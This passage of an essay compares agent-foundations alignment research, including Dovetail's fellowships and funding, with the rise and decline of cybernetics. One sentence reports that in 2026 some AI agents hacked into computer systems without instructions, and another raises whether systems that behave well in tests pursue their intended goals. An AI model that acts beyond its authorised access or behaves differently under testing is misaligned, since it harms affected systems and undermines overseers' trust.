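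Ngo's examples are again successes, although he accepts that some subjects have stayed messy. The sample should also include cybernetics. Feedback and information were new concepts that reorganised some subjects. Able people expected them to reorganise psychology and social science too, but they only partly did.

Researchers also disagree about whether the work has produced much. The field's best-known paper on cooperation between programs credits a result by one early contributor, who now calls agent foundations an extremely enjoyable area of mathematics and philosophy with little connection to the AI systems that companies are building. Another researcher thinks intelligence is too complicated for theories like those of physics, so any such theory has to rest on absurd simplifications. Ngo himself admits that nobody has yet built on some of the early results in a way that makes their depth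 obvious. Altair wrote in *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* (2025) that he had not produced a result in three years of research. Three years is short for pure mathematics, but the critics are right that the field needs more than promising questions.

### The measures of a discipline

Few writers have compared agent foundations with cybernetics, so the parallels between them are inference. The facts about each field come from people in it or from its historians.

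Cybernetics and agent foundations look most alike in that neither has an agreed set of problems. Umpleby wrote that cyberneticians never agreed on fundamentals. In *About this wiki*, Altair calls agent foundations "pre-paradigmatic" and says that "there are very few statements about the field that most researchers would agree on". But cybernetics had had about sixty years to reach agreement when Umpleby wrote, while agent foundations has had perhaps twenty.

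Work at Dovetail shows the effects of this lack of agreement. In its first fellowship, four people worked on four different projects, and Altair found it hard to follow them all. A later fellow, Vardhan, asked which agents can be described by a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. The thermostat that Virgo and colleagues analysed can be, since its only states are "on" and "off". Vardhan's question is clear, but answering it would not help much with the $5 and $10 puzzle, just as solving a problem about muscles did not help cyberneticians who studied families.

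Agent foundations has a better method than cybernetics had, because anyone trained in mathematics can check a proof, whereas nobody at the Macy conferences could check Kubie's account of neurosis. Its weakness is in choosing the definitions that a proof starts from. Dovetail says that almost all its ideas are "pre-mathematical", so a researcher first has to find the right formal terms for them. Conant and Ashby's mathematics was sound, but under their definition of "model", even a regulator that does the same thing whatever happens can count as one. Students can learn from textbooks how to prove theorems, but there is no comparable training in choosing what "agent" should mean.

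Agent theory has not yet produced results that outsiders need. Researchers at Google DeepMind may have come closest by proving that capable agents must contain world models, but companies can train agents without using that theorem. Cybernetics did better, at least early on, because radar engineers had a use for the Wiener filter within a few years.

Comparing Dovetail with von Foerster's laboratory at Illinois is useful for the institutional measures, since both were small groups that relied on outside grants.

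| | Biological Computer Laboratory, 1958–1976 | Dovetail, 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 25 grants, 17 of them from the armed forces | $60,000 from a charitable fund, then a grant from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) |
| Length of support | Military grants of one to four years | Fellowships of about ten weeks, some extended for up to a year |
| Training | Doctoral students, with no set curriculum | About six weeks for a newcomer to learn the main ideas, with no degree |
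| Main output | Machines, papers and doctorates | Posts on LessWrong, talks and some theorems |

Dovetail is far weaker than the laboratory was, as one would expect of such a new group. It had no university to give its members posts or degrees. By February 2025 it had paid its first four fellows about $24,000 for roughly 1,000 hours of work. Members listed on its website include an undergraduate and a master's student, who will need jobs elsewhere unless the field can offer them. Dovetail's *Research Fellowship (2026)* again offered a ten-week fellowship, for applicants based in Britain. By Turner's definition, agent foundations has not started to become a discipline.

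Altair thinks his community is wrong to publish so little in ordinary academic journals. Researchers in the field can publish on LessWrong without facing hostile referees, but a mathematician who needs a university job gets little credit for a forum post. Agent foundations does not yet have its own journal, while cybernetics had one and lost control of it.

Funders have judged agent theory partly by its reputation in neighbouring fields. Ngo has reconstructed the early AI safety grants of Open Philanthropy, a large American foundation. In 2016 it gave MIRI $500,000. In 2017 it gave MIRI $3.75 million, university groups almost $10 million, and OpenAI $30 million. The foundation's programme officer explained at the time that agent foundations did not have much support among AI researchers. Ngo objects that most of those researchers were poor judges because they did not yet take the risk from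 advanced AI seriously.

Von Foerster had the same difficulty with the referees of his late proposals. A field without an established body of specialists has to rely on outsiders to vouch for it. The outsiders aren't necessarily wrong, but such a field can seldom win funding by arguing about its own theory, and has to show neighbouring fields something they can use.

The field now has more than one funder, so it is less vulnerable than the Illinois laboratory was to one sponsor's change of policy. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists four funders for the learning-theoretic agenda, a neighbouring programme, including two British government bodies (ARIA and the AI Security Institute).

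### Differences that could change the outcome

Agent foundations has narrower aims than cybernetics. Its researchers want to make advanced AI safe, and they don't also try to explain kinship, neurosis and the steel industry. This could protect it from the kind of loose borrowing that led people to call reading out marks "feedback". But its concepts are broader than its aims. Altair says that agents do not depend on what they are made of, which is close to Ashby's description of cybernetics as the study of what things do. The learning-theoretic agenda is meant to cover both humans and the AI systems that people want. If a definition of "agent" has to fit a person, a company's chatbot and a machine nobody has built, it may end up as thin as the general similarities that Shalizi found in cybernetics.

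Agent foundations is also much less fashionable than cybernetics was. Very few people outside AI safety have heard of it, and Altair says that he turns away applicants who are only interested in AI in general. Being unfashionable keeps out people who would leave when the fashion changed, but it also means fewer students and less money.

The most important difference from cybernetics is that other people already build agents without agent theory. Cyberneticians competed with symbolic AI when neither could build much. Today companies train agents with large amounts of data and computing power, and Ngo concedes that this approach has brought general AI much closer without any fundamentally new understanding of intelligence. He says the other side of the debate has correctly predicted how AI would develop.

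That makes agent foundations easy to ignore, but it could also provide what cybernetics lacked, people with definite problems for the theory to solve. AI developers, for example, need to find out whether a system that behaves well in tests is pursuing the goal they intended. In 2026 some AI agents hacked into computer systems without instructions to do so, which makes the question harder to put off. The steam engine offers a partial precedent. Engineers were running engines long before physicists had a full theory of heat, and the engines gave physicists something to measure. Research on heat also helped engineers, since James Watt's improved engine owed something to Joseph Black's work. Agent foundations can benefit in this way only if some of its researchers study existing agents, which Altair says would not help with his own questions.

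If agent theory found users, it would face a problem that Wiener knew well. He could not publish his theory of prediction for use in telephones without also making it available for aiming guns. A good theory of agents would presumably help people build more capable agents as well as safer ones, and several researchers have raised this concern with Ngo. He believes that conceptual work helps safety much more than capability, but says he has not yet explained why.

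### The hopeful and the discouraging readings

On the hopeful reading, agent foundations doesn't need to become a discipline. The Wiener filter, the law of requisite variety and the internal model principle are all still in use, even though cybernetics did not last as a discipline. A theorem about agents could last in the same way, even if researchers never agree on what an agent is. The work on world models is the best evidence for this so far. DeepMind researchers proved a theorem, Dovetail set its extension as a problem, and a newcomer extended the theorem within months. Mathematics ordinarily builds up this way, but cybernetics produced few such sequences of results outside control and communication engineering.

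The discouraging reading is that the general theory never arrives and the parts that survive are the wrong ones for alignment. Control engineering lasted partly because engineers let the customer choose the goal. The theorem on world models also leaves goals aside, since it doesn't cover what an agent would pursue without instructions. Wiener's warning was about purposes, and alignment researchers most need to know how a trained system comes to have a goal and whether it will keep it, the question on which cybernetics made the least progress.

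Timing also matters more now. Cybernetic ideas could take decades to reach engineering and neuroscience without much harm, but agent foundations researchers want a theory before anyone builds the systems it describes. If they are right about the danger, a good theory that arrives twenty years late would come too late to help, like the warning to the factory owner in Wiener's example, who learns that he should have stopped making bottles six months earlier.

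One case cannot show which reading is correct. Cybernetics is a natural comparison because it resembles agent foundations and because it failed as a discipline, but choosing a case for those reasons makes failure look more likely than it is. Someone could instead choose expected utility, which von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern put into its modern form in the 1940s and which economists still teach as a general theory of choice. Historians also disagree about why cybernetics failed, so nobody can say with confidence that agent foundations shares the cause.

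The history of cybernetics shows that talent, money and good theorems were not enough to produce a general theory of purposeful systems. It also suggests that if agent foundations is doing better, we would expect people trained by one group to solve problems set by another, researchers to start using one another's definitions, and engineers with no interest in the field to use its results because they need them.
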